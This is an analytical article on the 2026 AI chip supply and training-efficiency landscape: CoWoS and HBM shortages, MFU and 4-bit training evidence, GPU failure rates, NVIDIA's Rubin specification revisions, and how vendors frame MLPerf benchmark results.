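Customers want more CoWoS packages than TSMC can make. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply was still short in the third quarter of 2026, and that NVIDIA and Apple took most of TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging capacity. In October, Taiwanese media reported that TSMC was considering raising its CoWoS prices by 10–20%.

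Estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity differ.

| Source | Wafers a month, 2026 | Wafers a month, 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry estimates cited by TrendForce | over 106,000 | 227,000 | 2.1× |
| China Times | over 130,000 | 200,000 | 1.5× |

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives the TrendForce numbers, and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* gives those from China Times. TSMC has promised growth of more than 80% a year through 2027 for CoWoS and SoIC together, which is between the two.

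The number of packages grows more slowly than the number of wafers because each package is getting larger. A 9.5-reticle interposer has 1.7 times the area of a 5.5-reticle one. If every customer switched from the smaller size to the larger, 80% more wafers would yield only about 4% more packages, though each would contain more silicon.

New equipment can now take eight months to arrive, up from three to six. Testing is also slowing production. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the H100's generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. TSMC has hired GlobalFoundries, another foundry, to make interposers in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract, but production will not increase until the first half of 2028.

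Some customers are looking for alternatives to TSMC's packaging. Google plans to use Intel's EMIB-T for a TPU codenamed Humufish, according to a SemiAnalysis report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*. Kuo expects that chip in the second half of 2027, which would give Intel about a year to raise EMIB-T's yield from 90% in validation to something close to TSMC's.

Memory may stay scarce for longer. By August 2026, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had reportedly sold all their HBM production through 2027. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects 2027 to be the worst year of the shortage and supply to remain tight through 2030.

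HBM also worsens the shortage of ordinary memory. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as standard DRAM, and that HBM4 could take close to four times as much. At those ratios, the 288 gigabytes in one Rubin GPU use wafer capacity that could have produced roughly 900–1,150 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

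## From rated speed to training throughput

In a training run, a GPU's arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for memory and for other GPUs. The chip also slows its clock when it reaches its power limit, and a single failed part can stop the whole run.

### Measuring utilization

The usual measure of utilization, *model FLOP utilization* (MFU), counts only the operations the model needs, not those that a GPU repeats to save memory. For a dense model it is roughly

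**MFU ≈ (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (chips × peak rate × time)**

More exact estimates add the work of the attention step, which grows with the length of the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this work at 12 × layers × model width × text length for each token.

Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run is the best-documented large run in BF16. The model has 405 billion parameters, so training on each token takes about 2.43 trillion operations. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each of the 16,384 H100s did about 400 trillion operations per second, which is enough to process about 165 tokens per second. The H100's BF16 peak is 989 trillion operations per second, so the MFU was about 40% (Meta gives 41%).

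MFU depends on which peak speed is used to calculate it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between GPUs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives about 250 billion operations per token and 273 billion tokens a day, which works out to 385 trillion operations per second for each GPU. DeepSeek divided this by the BF16 peak and got an MFU of 38.9%. But the run did most of its multiplications in FP8, which has twice the peak speed, and dividing by the FP8 peak gives 19.5%. Counting the half of the attention calculation that the model never uses raises the two figures to 43.7% and 21.8%.

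There is no agreed rule for which peak speed to use when calculating model FLOPs utilization (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) uses the chip's peak for the number format in which the model trains, while *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, always uses the BF16 peak. A fixed BF16 peak makes it easy to compare the useful speed of two runs on the same chip. However, for runs in other formats, the result doesn't show how much of the chip's arithmetic capacity was used, and for a 4-bit run it can exceed 100%.

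In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) measured the gap between rated and real speed by training an 8-billion-parameter model on GB200s, which are Blackwell GPUs. A GB200's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic is four times its peak speed in BF16.

| Method | Tokens per second per GPU | MFU, BF16 peak | MFU, 4-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,812 | 43.6% | — |
| NVFP4 with NVIDIA's standard software | 27,622 | 64.0% | 16.0% |
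| Hu's fastest 4-bit method | 37,877 | 87.7% | 21.9% |

The rated speed was four times that of BF16, but training ran 1.5 times as fast with the standard software and 2.0 times as fast with Hu's. Those speedups would result if 43% and 67% of the BF16 run's time, respectively, were cut to a quarter and the rest stayed the same.

### Operations per byte

Much of the time that does not shrink as chips get faster is spent moving data. A chip's peak rate divided by its memory bandwidth is the minimum number of operations it must perform per byte moved to keep memory from limiting its speed.

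| Chip and format | Peak (trillion operations/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 591 |
| GB200, BF16 | 2,500 | 8 | 313 |
| GB200, NVFP4 | 10,000 | 8 | 1,250 |
| Rubin, BF16 | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 17,500 | 19.2 | 911 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 35,000 | 19.2 | 1,823 |

Rubin needs fewer operations per byte moved than the H100 to reach its rated speed in BF16. In NVFP4, it needs about six times as many as the H100 does in BF16. NVFP4 numbers are shorter, so each byte holds more of them, which offsets part of the increase. Per number moved, the requirement rises from about 590 operations for the H100 in BF16 to about 1,025 for Rubin in NVFP4.

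Large matrix multiplications do enough operations per byte to exceed the threshold. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows takes 2*n*³ operations and moves three matrices of *n*² numbers each, reading two and writing one. In BF16, at 2 bytes per number, this comes to *n*/3 operations per byte, so the H100 needs matrices with about 885 rows. On Rubin, with NVFP4 inputs and a BF16 result, the ratio is 0.64*n*, and the matrices need about 2,850 rows. Hu's model, which is small by current standards, has matrices of 4,096 by 14,336.

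*Mixture-of-experts* models have smaller matrices. They send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. In NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, an expert's first matrix is 1,024 by 2,688, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). By the same count, multiplying this matrix by a batch of tokens gives at most about 925 operations per byte, however large the batch. That is below the NVFP4 threshold of both Blackwell and Rubin. The chip can avoid this limit by converting the results to 4 bits before writing them to memory.

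Other steps fall far below the threshold on any chip, so a faster matrix unit doesn't speed them up. *Vera Rubin NVL72*, an engineer's analysis of the Rubin rack, lists normalization, softmax (which turns scores into proportions) and operations that treat each number separately among these steps. For example, adding two BF16 numbers takes one operation but moves 6 bytes.

Training in 4 bits adds conversion steps. The chip has to read the BF16 numbers, find the largest in each block, scale the block and write it back. NVFP4 also has a scale factor for the whole matrix, so the chip cannot finish any block until it has found the largest number in the matrix. Hu merged these conversions with neighboring calculations, which reduced memory reads and writes. His fastest method also used MXFP4, a 4-bit format that needs only a scale factor for each block of 32 numbers. That method ran with larger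 batches than the standard software, so only part of its speed advantage comes from the merging.

### Communication and waiting

No single GPU can hold a large model, so developers spread it over many. One way is a *pipeline*, in which each group of GPUs, or stage, holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. At the start and end of every training step, some stages have nothing to do. Engineers call this idle time a *bubble*. In Meta's version of the method,

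**idle time ÷ working time = (stages − 1) ÷ (sections per stage × small batches)**

Meta trained Llama 3 with 16 pipeline stages. When it went from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384, it kept the total batch the same, so each pipeline received 16 sequences per step instead of 32. If each sequence was one small batch and each stage held eight sections, which would fit the model's 126 layers, the bubble would have grown from 6% to 12% of the working time. That alone would lower MFU from 43% to about 41%, the drop Meta measured. MFU fell further, to 38%, when Meta trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens.

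ByteDance had seen a similar decline on older GPUs. In *MegaScale* (2024), its MFU fell from 59.1% to 55.2% as the cluster grew to 12,288 GPUs while the total batch size stayed the same.

DeepSeek lost about 2 seconds of each 19.9-second step to the bubble. It also used 20 of each H800's 132 processing blocks to handle messages between GPUs, which left the matrix units in those blocks idle, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). To limit the traffic, DeepSeek designed the model so that each token goes to experts on at most four servers.

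Better software can recover some of these losses. In three months, NVIDIA raised the speed of the GB300, an improved Blackwell, on DeepSeek-V3 by 27%. It credits 8% to overlapping communication with arithmetic, 8% to merging calculations and running them without step-by-step CPU control, 5% to routing tokens faster and 4% to balancing pipeline stages better. Multiplied together, these four gains account for the full 27%, but NVIDIA also lists 8-bit attention without giving a figure, so the separate figures probably overlap a little.

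The first three rows below come from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's training software, and the last row comes from NVIDIA's later update. All four rows are for DeepSeek-V3.

| GPU | Trillion operations/s per GPU | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 368 | 19% |
| GB200 | 1,048 | 21% |
| GB300, March 2026 | 1,233 | 25% |
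| GB300, June 2026 | 1,648 | 33% |

In benchmarks by NVIDIA, which sells the chips, the GB200 was 2.8 times as fast as the H100, although its 8-bit rating is only 2.5 times as high. Training speed can rise by more than the rating if the chips also spend less time waiting. The GB200's rack closely links 72 GPUs, while H100 servers usually link eight. The GB300 was faster than the GB200 despite having the same 8-bit rating, which NVIDIA attributes to more memory and a larger power budget. With more memory, developers can split the model into fewer pieces, which then exchange less data. The benchmarks do not include the interruptions that occur in a training run lasting months.

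### Clock speed and the power limit

When a chip reaches its power limit, it lowers its clock speed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a stress test in which B300 GPUs ran large matrix multiplications continuously. The power limit was active in 99.3% of readings. Across the matrix shapes in the test, the median clock speed fell 18%, from 1,174 to 960 megahertz, and throughput fell 15%, from 1,366 to 1,163 trillion operations per second. Throughput may fall less in a training run, because GPUs pause for communication.

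Memory and arithmetic share a chip's power budget. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) compared the H100 with the H200, which has faster memory, on 64-bit matrix multiplication. At the same power limit, the H100 was slightly faster because the H200's memory drew more power and left less for the processing blocks. Faster memory can therefore slow calculations that don't need the extra bandwidth.

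Heat also reduces throughput. Llama 3's training throughput varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs ran at lower clock speeds in the midday heat. Uneven cooling slows training more than you would expect from the average temperature, because GPUs that exchange results at every step have to wait for the slowest one. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) found that differences in airflow and power delivery left some GPUs with lower clock speeds than others.

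### Hardware failures

In most large runs, one failed GPU stops all the others. Operators replace it, reload the last saved copy of the model and continue from there. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of the Llama 3 run, about one every three hours, and traced 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. If the 41% MFU covers only the time the run was active, utilization over the whole period was at least 37%.

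Reliability has since improved at that scale. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3 at eight GPUs per server. ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

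Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes for training on 100,000 GPUs. A restart takes up to 10 minutes, partly because setting up the connections between GPUs takes about 200 seconds at that size, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%.

This figure depends heavily on the failure rate. With eight GPUs per server, one failure every 18 minutes is almost three times the failure rate per server in the 32,000-GPU job. At the smaller job's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and restarts of the same length would leave 80% of the time for training.

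Meta divided the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others keep training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. Meta checked the effect on model quality only by extrapolating from experiments with 256 GPUs, which showed no significant harm.

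HBM caused 23% of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, more than any other cause. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, cites a study that found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on H100s with 96 gigabytes as on A100s with 40. The difference in memory capacity explains a factor of 2.4 at most. If the trend continues, Rubin's 288 gigabytes will make failures more frequent.

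### Training in 8 and 4 bits

A higher rated speed for short numbers is useful only if the model learns nearly as well with them. Researchers usually test this by comparing the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with that of a run in a longer format. The main evidence for FP8 comes from DeepSeek. The evidence for NVFP4 starts with NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). NVIDIA then trained two much larger models in the format, Nemotron 3 Super and the model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on smaller models.

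| Source | Format | Parameters (active per token) | Tokens | Extra loss | Kept in higher precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, two test models | FP8 | 16 and 230 billion in total | about 1 trillion | under 0.25% over BF16 | Attention, embeddings, output layer, normalization, expert routing |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | under 1%, then just over 1.5%, over FP8 | 16% of linear layers, attention, embeddings, output layer |
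| *Nemotron 3 Super* | NVFP4 | 121 (13) billion | 25 trillion | — | Last 15% of the network, attention, embeddings and some others |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | NVFP4 | 550 (55) billion | 20 trillion | under 0.4% on average over BF16 | Last 15% of the network, attention, embeddings and some others |
| Agrusa and colleagues, dense | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% over BF16 | Last 15% of the network |
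| Agrusa and colleagues, experts | NVFP4 | 30 (3) billion | 1 trillion | under 0.81% over BF16 | Last 15% of the network |
| Hu | NVFP4, MXFP4 | 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.87–6.53% over BF16 | Output layer; in the best 4-bit run, also the last 4 of 32 blocks |

The case for FP8 is strong. DeepSeek's gap was within the random variation between runs, and the company went on to train the full 671-billion-parameter model on 14.8 trillion tokens. But the H800's matrix units kept only about 14 bits when adding FP8 products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek moved the running totals to ordinary 32-bit circuits after every 128 products.

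The last layers of a network are the hardest to train in 4 bits. NVIDIA found that training broke down when every linear layer used NVFP4, because the final layers need more range and precision. Agrusa and colleagues used a better method, but their 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after 300 billion tokens unless the last 15% of the network stayed in BF16.

They also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Hu's runs ended at 160 billion tokens, and most of them used 4 bits in every block. The runs are good evidence on speed but too short to show that those methods would keep working through a full training run. In these runs, the fastest method had the largest loss gap, 6.53%. Mixing the numbers in a certain way before one of the multiplications cut the gap to 2.11% and reduced speed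 by less than 2%.

Nemotron 3 Ultra is the strongest evidence that 4-bit training works at scale, but NVIDIA had no complete BF16 run for comparison. Instead, NVIDIA took copies of the model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses. This measures how much a model recovers after switching to BF16, but a model trained in BF16 from the start could have been better still. Late in training the model became unstable, and switching to BF16 did not help, so the 4-bit arithmetic at that point was not the cause. The test does not rule out damage from 4-bit training on the previous 16 trillion tokens.

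Nemotron 3 Super had a different side effect, with 7% of its parameters receiving corrections of exactly zero by the end of training. In a smaller test model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero corrections as BF16 because it rounded very small ones to zero.

A small loss gap does not always show up in tests of ability. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model trained in 4-bit precision scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while the same model trained in FP8 scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model scored about 3 points lower on coding, which NVIDIA suspects was noise. But closing even a small loss gap can take substantial extra compute. If doubling the training compute lowers the loss by 3%, making up a 1% gap takes about 26% more compute, and making up a 0.4% gap takes about 10% more. A 4-bit run that was 1.5 times as fast but ended with a 1% higher loss would then have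 an effective speedup of only about 1.2 times.

### From a 3.5-fold rating to a training speedup

From the GB200 to Rubin, peak speed rises by a factor of 3.5 in NVFP4 but only 1.6 in BF16, while memory bandwidth rises by a factor of 2.4. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72*, the links between GPUs are twice as fast.

Suppose that a run on the GB200 spends 60% of its time limited by arithmetic, 25% by memory and 15% by communication. These shares are assumptions, since they differ from model to model. If all the arithmetic is in 4 bits, the speedup is

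1 ÷ (0.60/3.5 + 0.25/2.4 + 0.15/2) ≈ 2.9

But the evidence above suggests keeping about 15% of the network in higher precision. Each operation in that part, if done in BF16, takes four times as long as one in the rest, so 15% of the matrix work takes 41% of the arithmetic time. That part becomes only 1.6 times as fast, so the arithmetic as a whole becomes 2.3 times as fast instead of 3.5.

| Assumptions | Speedup over GB200 |
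|---|---|
| Limited only by 4-bit arithmetic | 3.5× |
| 60% arithmetic, 25% memory, 15% communication | 2.9× |
| Same, with 15% of the matrix work in BF16 | 2.3× |
| Same, and communication takes as long as before | 2.0× |
| All arithmetic in BF16, faster links | 1.8× |

Under these assumptions, a 4-bit run would thus speed up by a factor of 2.0 to 2.9. Developers could move toward the upper end by using FP8 instead of BF16 for the sensitive layers, because Rubin's FP8 rating is also 3.5 times Blackwell's. In its 2025 study, NVIDIA considered 8 bits acceptable for these layers. The calculation treats arithmetic, memory traffic and communication as happening one after another. Overlapping them more fully on Rubin than on the GB200 would raise the speedup.

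NVIDIA projects that training a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month would take only a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as Blackwell GPUs. This implies four times the training throughput per GPU, a larger gain than any in the table.

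## How chip designers' claims are stated and checked

In November 2026 NVIDIA published its first timed training runs on Rubin, which showed a smaller gain than the fourfold one it had projected. Readers sometimes take a number that is correct for one format, system size or model and apply it to another. This is more common than chip designers publishing false numbers, which they seldom do.

### True figures, misleading comparisons

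NVIDIA rates each Rubin GPU at 50,000 trillion NVFP4 operations per second for inference and 35,000 trillion for training. According to the footnotes, the inference rating is sparse and the training rating is dense. On earlier chips, sparsity required forcing half of a model's numbers to zero, which made the model less accurate, so few developers used it. Rubin instead detects zeros already in the data and skips them. Chu and colleagues explain that Rubin's speed therefore depends on how many zeros there are, and they report that many engineers doubt the method will work well. NVIDIA's claim that Rubin is five times as fast as the GB200 compares Rubin's sparse rating with the GB200's dense rating of 10,000 trillion, while the ratio of their dense ratings is 3.5.

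The same product page describes a 100-megawatt data center with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. Its rated speed in sparse NVFP4 is 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, 12.5 times its rated speed of 1.6 × 10²⁰ in BF16.

Both totals are one GPU's rating multiplied by 40,000, but it is doubtful that the power supply can run that many GPUs at their full rating. A hundred megawatts provides 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment, and the GPU alone can draw up to 2.3 kilowatts. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, describes an inference test in which a system with 32 Rubin GPUs drew 101 kilowatts, or about 3.2 kilowatts per GPU. NVIDIA fits 40,000 GPUs within the supply by running them at lower power. It expects this to have little effect on performance, but the totals don't account for any loss.

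Other claims compare systems of different sizes. Many of these use times from MLPerf Training, a shared benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a specified model to a specified quality. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* contrasts NVIDIA's 4.46 minutes on one test with 58.63 minutes for the nearest alternative, a 13-fold gap. NVIDIA's system used 1,024 GPUs, while the alternative used 16 AMD GPUs. Mujtaba's charts give a time of 49 minutes for 16 NVIDIA GPUs, which reduces the gap to 1.2-fold.

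AMD (2026) wrote that it had "matched the scale of NVIDIA's largest MLPerf Training submission" when a partner trained an image generator on 512 AMD GPUs. This was true only for the image generator, because NVIDIA's partners trained language models on 8,192 GPUs in the same round. The AMD GPUs, which were MI300Xs from 2023, also took longer to train the image generator, at 74 minutes compared with 17 minutes for 512 NVIDIA GB300s.

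In November 2026 Google announced that 8,192 of its Ironwood TPUs had trained the benchmark's DeepSeek-V3 model in 1.70 minutes, and claimed "scaling up to 4,096 chips with 96% efficiency". The efficiency figure covers scaling only up to half the number of chips used in the 1.70-minute run. IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* lists all three of Google's times, which readers can use to calculate the efficiency up to 8,192 chips.

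| Ironwood chips | Time (minutes) | Speedup over 2,048 chips | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.03 | — | — |
| 4,096 | 2.62 | 1.92× | 96% |
| 8,192 | 1.70 | 2.96× | 74% |

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out NVIDIA GPUs, was less precise when it reported "near-linear scaling efficiency" from 2,048 to 8,192 GB300s in June. Its times were 5.54 and 2.02 minutes, so four times as many GPUs gave a 2.7-fold speedup, an efficiency of 69%.

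A seller can also pick a slow baseline. In November CoreWeave said that 256 Rubin GPUs had trained DeepSeek-V3 in 17.65 minutes, 2.7 times as fast as its own entry with 256 GB200s, which therefore took about 48 minutes. But the benchmark's June results already included a time of 33.4 minutes for 256 GB200s. CoreWeave's Rubin system was 1.9 times as fast as that.

The choice of workload can matter more than any of this. Koparkar reports that Rubin delivers more than 10 times the throughput per watt of the GB300 when running Kimi K3, a large open model, at 50 tokens per second or more for each user. In training, NVIDIA's measured gain over the GB300 is 1.4 to 2 times per GPU. AMD also based a claim on running a model, saying its MI455X was up to 30% faster than Rubin on DeepSeek-R1. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* notes that AMD compared its own laboratory measurement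 with a result NVIDIA had published earlier. The test also supplied all the requests at once, so slow responses to individual users did not count against either chip.

Projections are harder to test because nobody outside the company can reproduce them. A footnote on NVIDIA's product page marks the claim of "one-fourth the number of GPUs" as projected and subject to change, but the page's introduction repeats the claim without that warning.

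### The Rubin revision

Even a rating for a chip already in production can change. NVIDIA revised Rubin's memory bandwidth three times in 18 months, raising it twice and then lowering it. It also lowered the speed of NVLink, the connection between the GPUs in a rack.

| Date | Memory bandwidth per GPU (TB/s) | NVLink per GPU (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 | — |
| September 2025 | 20.5 | — |
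| January 2026 | 22 | 3.6 |
| September 2026 | 19.2 | 3.0 |

Chu and colleagues write that NVIDIA made the increases to catch up with the bandwidth of AMD's MI450 family, and that it asked memory makers for HBM4 well above the standard speed. In January 2026 the research firm TrendForce reported that all three makers had gone back to redesign their memory, while NVIDIA said its suppliers were on track. In February Chu and colleagues expected the first Rubin GPUs to ship at closer to 20 terabytes per second, which proved nearly right.

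NVIDIA did not announce the reduction. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, IT之家 found it by comparing NVIDIA's October documentation with a copy from June, and Wccftech then used archived pages to date the edit to between September 1 and 11. The new figures had been on NVIDIA's site for at least six weeks before anyone reported them. By then, partners including Microsoft and Google Cloud were running Rubin racks.

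Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* reports that NVIDIA reduced NVLink's bandwidth because it could not keep the signals clean at 56 gigahertz and had to drop to 47. This 16% drop in frequency is close to the 17% cut in bandwidth, so the explanation is plausible, but NVIDIA has not confirmed it.

The specifications of the eight-GPU Rubin server fell more: memory from 2.3 to 2 terabytes, total bandwidth from 176 to 130 terabytes per second, and the dense NVFP4 rating from 280,000 to 270,000 trillion operations per second. TechRadar suggests two explanations for the memory. NVIDIA could be using eight smaller stacks per GPU at the standard HBM4 speed. With 32 gigabytes in each stack, the server would have 2.05 terabytes of memory and 131 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Or NVIDIA could be switching off one of the eight usual stacks,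 which would leave 2.02 terabytes and 134 terabytes per second. Both explanations fit the new capacity, but the smaller stacks fit the published bandwidth slightly better.

Several NVIDIA pages still showed the old numbers. The server's page listed 22 and 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU, next to system totals that no longer matched, and NVIDIA's technical article from July gave the same two figures. Two months after the edit, NVIDIA (2026) published its Rubin benchmark results with an AI-generated summary that again gave NVLink's speed as 3.6 terabytes per second.

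The rack's ratings in operations per second stayed the same, because they don't depend on memory, but they became harder to reach. To reach its NVFP4 rating, Rubin now has to do about 1,820 operations for each byte it moves, up from 1,590 at the old bandwidth. In July AMD had advertised 6% more memory bandwidth than NVIDIA's rack, and with NVIDIA's new figure the lead is 19%. Rubin still has almost 50% more bandwidth than NVIDIA first promised in 2025, so the revision hurt only customers who had planned around the 2026 figure.

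### How MLPerf Training works

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, which depends on both bandwidth and peak speed. MLCommons, an industry consortium, chooses the models, the data and the quality each model has to reach, and publishes a new round of results about twice a year. Each company trains the model on its own system and submits the time with its code and logs. Other entrants can inspect these before publication, so competitors with a motive to find mistakes do much of the checking. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) describes the tests as covering the full system, including software.

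In the *closed* division, everyone has to train the same reference model. The *open* division allows more changes, and one of its entries shows why the restriction matters. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the server maker HPE describes several runs training Llama 3.1 405B, all on the same hardware, a single GB300 rack. The first run took 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up phase, in which the model learns in smaller steps, cut the time to 158 minutes, and also reducing the batch size cut it to 50 minutes.

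Entrants in the closed division can still choose their number format, but the quality target limits which formats they can use. A format that speeds up the arithmetic but makes the model learn poorly will miss the target or need more steps to reach it, a problem that a count of operations per second would not reveal. Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2026) report in *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* that one of AMD's two language-model tests never reached the target in 4-bit MXFP4 alone, so AMD had to switch to FP8 partway through the run.

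### The 2026 results

MLCommons published round v6.0 on June 16, 2026. The table shows times from Mujtaba's charts for systems with equal numbers of GPUs. In the LoRA test, the system trains only a small set of added parameters, and the model's original parameters stay fixed.

| Model | GPUs | GB300 (minutes) | GB200 or B200 (minutes) | AMD MI355X (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, LoRA | 8 | 5.61 | 7.86 | 8.27 |
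| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 63.5 | 82.2 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 27.6 | 33.4 | — |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 5.54 | 7.84 | — |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 3.34 | — |

NVIDIA said the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200. On DeepSeek-V3, it was 1.2 times as fast with 256 GPUs and 1.65 times as fast with 8,192. Networks and software matter more at the larger size, so the 1.65 figure may partly reflect differences between the data centers.

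AMD said its MI355X came within 5% of NVIDIA's B200 on the LoRA test and within 6% on Llama 3.1 8B. The table supports both figures. Mujtaba labels the eight-GPU NVIDIA systems GB200, but they are almost certainly B200 servers, because the performance gaps match the ones AMD reported. But the B200 was no longer NVIDIA's fastest chip. The MI355X took 47% longer than the GB300 on the LoRA test and 37% longer on Llama 3.1 8B.

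Round v6.1 followed on November 16 and included the first Rubin results. NVIDIA compared them with its GB300 entries at the same number of GPUs.

| Model | Type | GPUs | Rubin's speed relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language, mixture of experts | 1,024 | 2.0× |
| gpt-oss 20B | Language, mixture of experts | 64 | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language, dense | 72 | 1.6× |
| Llama 2 70B, LoRA | Language, dense | 72 | 1.5× |
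| FLUX.1 | Image generation | 72 | 1.5× |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4× |
| DLRMv4 | Recommendations | 128 | 1.4× |

All seven gains are smaller than the increase in peak speed. The GB300's dense NVFP4 rating is 50% higher than the GB200's, so Rubin's is 2.3 times the GB300's. At 8-bit precision, where the GB300 is no faster than the GB200, Rubin's rating is 3.5 times the GB300's. If the GB300s in the DeepSeek-V3 test ran at 33% of their 8-bit peak, the figure NVIDIA reported in June, Rubin ran at about 18% of its own.

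Rubin also uses more power. Chu and colleagues give its limit as 2,300 watts, 64% above the 1,400-watt maximum for a Blackwell GPU. Of the seven models, only DeepSeek-V3 sped up by more than 64%. NVIDIA also offers an 1,800-watt setting, and it did not publish the power used in its training runs. If the GPUs ran at their full limits, the other six models gained no speed per watt, and some of them trained more slowly per watt than on Blackwell.

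These results allow a first test of the claim that developers would need a quarter as many GPUs with Rubin as with the GB200. Koparkar reports that 256 Rubin GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 in 16 minutes. The GB200 entry from June took 33.4 minutes, so Rubin was 2.1 times as fast, near the bottom of the 2.0–2.9 range estimated in the previous section. At that ratio, a developer would need about half as many GPUs. NVIDIA's projection is for a model about 15 times as large as DeepSeek-V3, which could benefit more from the new rack. Rubin's software will also improve, and NVIDIA has already reported shorter times on three models from reruns that MLCommons has not verified. But if better software made Rubin 27% faster, as it did for the GB300 in three months, the ratio would still be only 2.7.

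Google's entries were the strongest from a rival to NVIDIA. It had used only NVIDIA GPUs in June, but 4 of its 10 results in November came from its own TPUs. NVIDIA had the fastest DeepSeek-V3 time, 1.38 minutes on 10,240 GB300s, but its system used almost the same amount of chip time as Google's, about 14,100 chip-minutes compared with 13,900. A smaller cluster of 1,024 GB300s needed only 8,200 chip-minutes. The fastest MLPerf times are a poor guide to a chip's efficiency because the winner usually wins by using more chips.

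### AMD's 3.5-fold gain

AMD's main claim from v6.0 is that its speed on the LoRA test rose 3.5-fold from the MI300X in June 2025 to the MI355X in June 2026. AMD credits the new chip, better software and the move from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. Results from the round in between make it possible to roughly separate their effects.

In November 2025 AMD entered the MI355X for the first time, still using 8-bit numbers. WhatPSU's *AMD Instinct MI350 Series Debuts in MLPerf 5.1 Training Benchmarks* gives the gain over the MI300X at that point as up to 2.8 times. Over the next seven months, according to Arunachalam and colleagues, the MI355X improved by another 19%. If that means 19% less time, the two steps account for the whole claim:

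2.8 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 3.5

The first step includes gains from both the chip and its software. The MI355X is rated at about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 1.9 times the MI300X's 2,600 trillion. That leaves a factor of about 1.5 to attribute to faster memory and better software.

| Part of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Higher 8-bit rating | 1.9× |
| Faster memory and better software, to November 2025 | 1.5× |
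| 4-bit numbers and further software work, to June 2026 | 1.2× |

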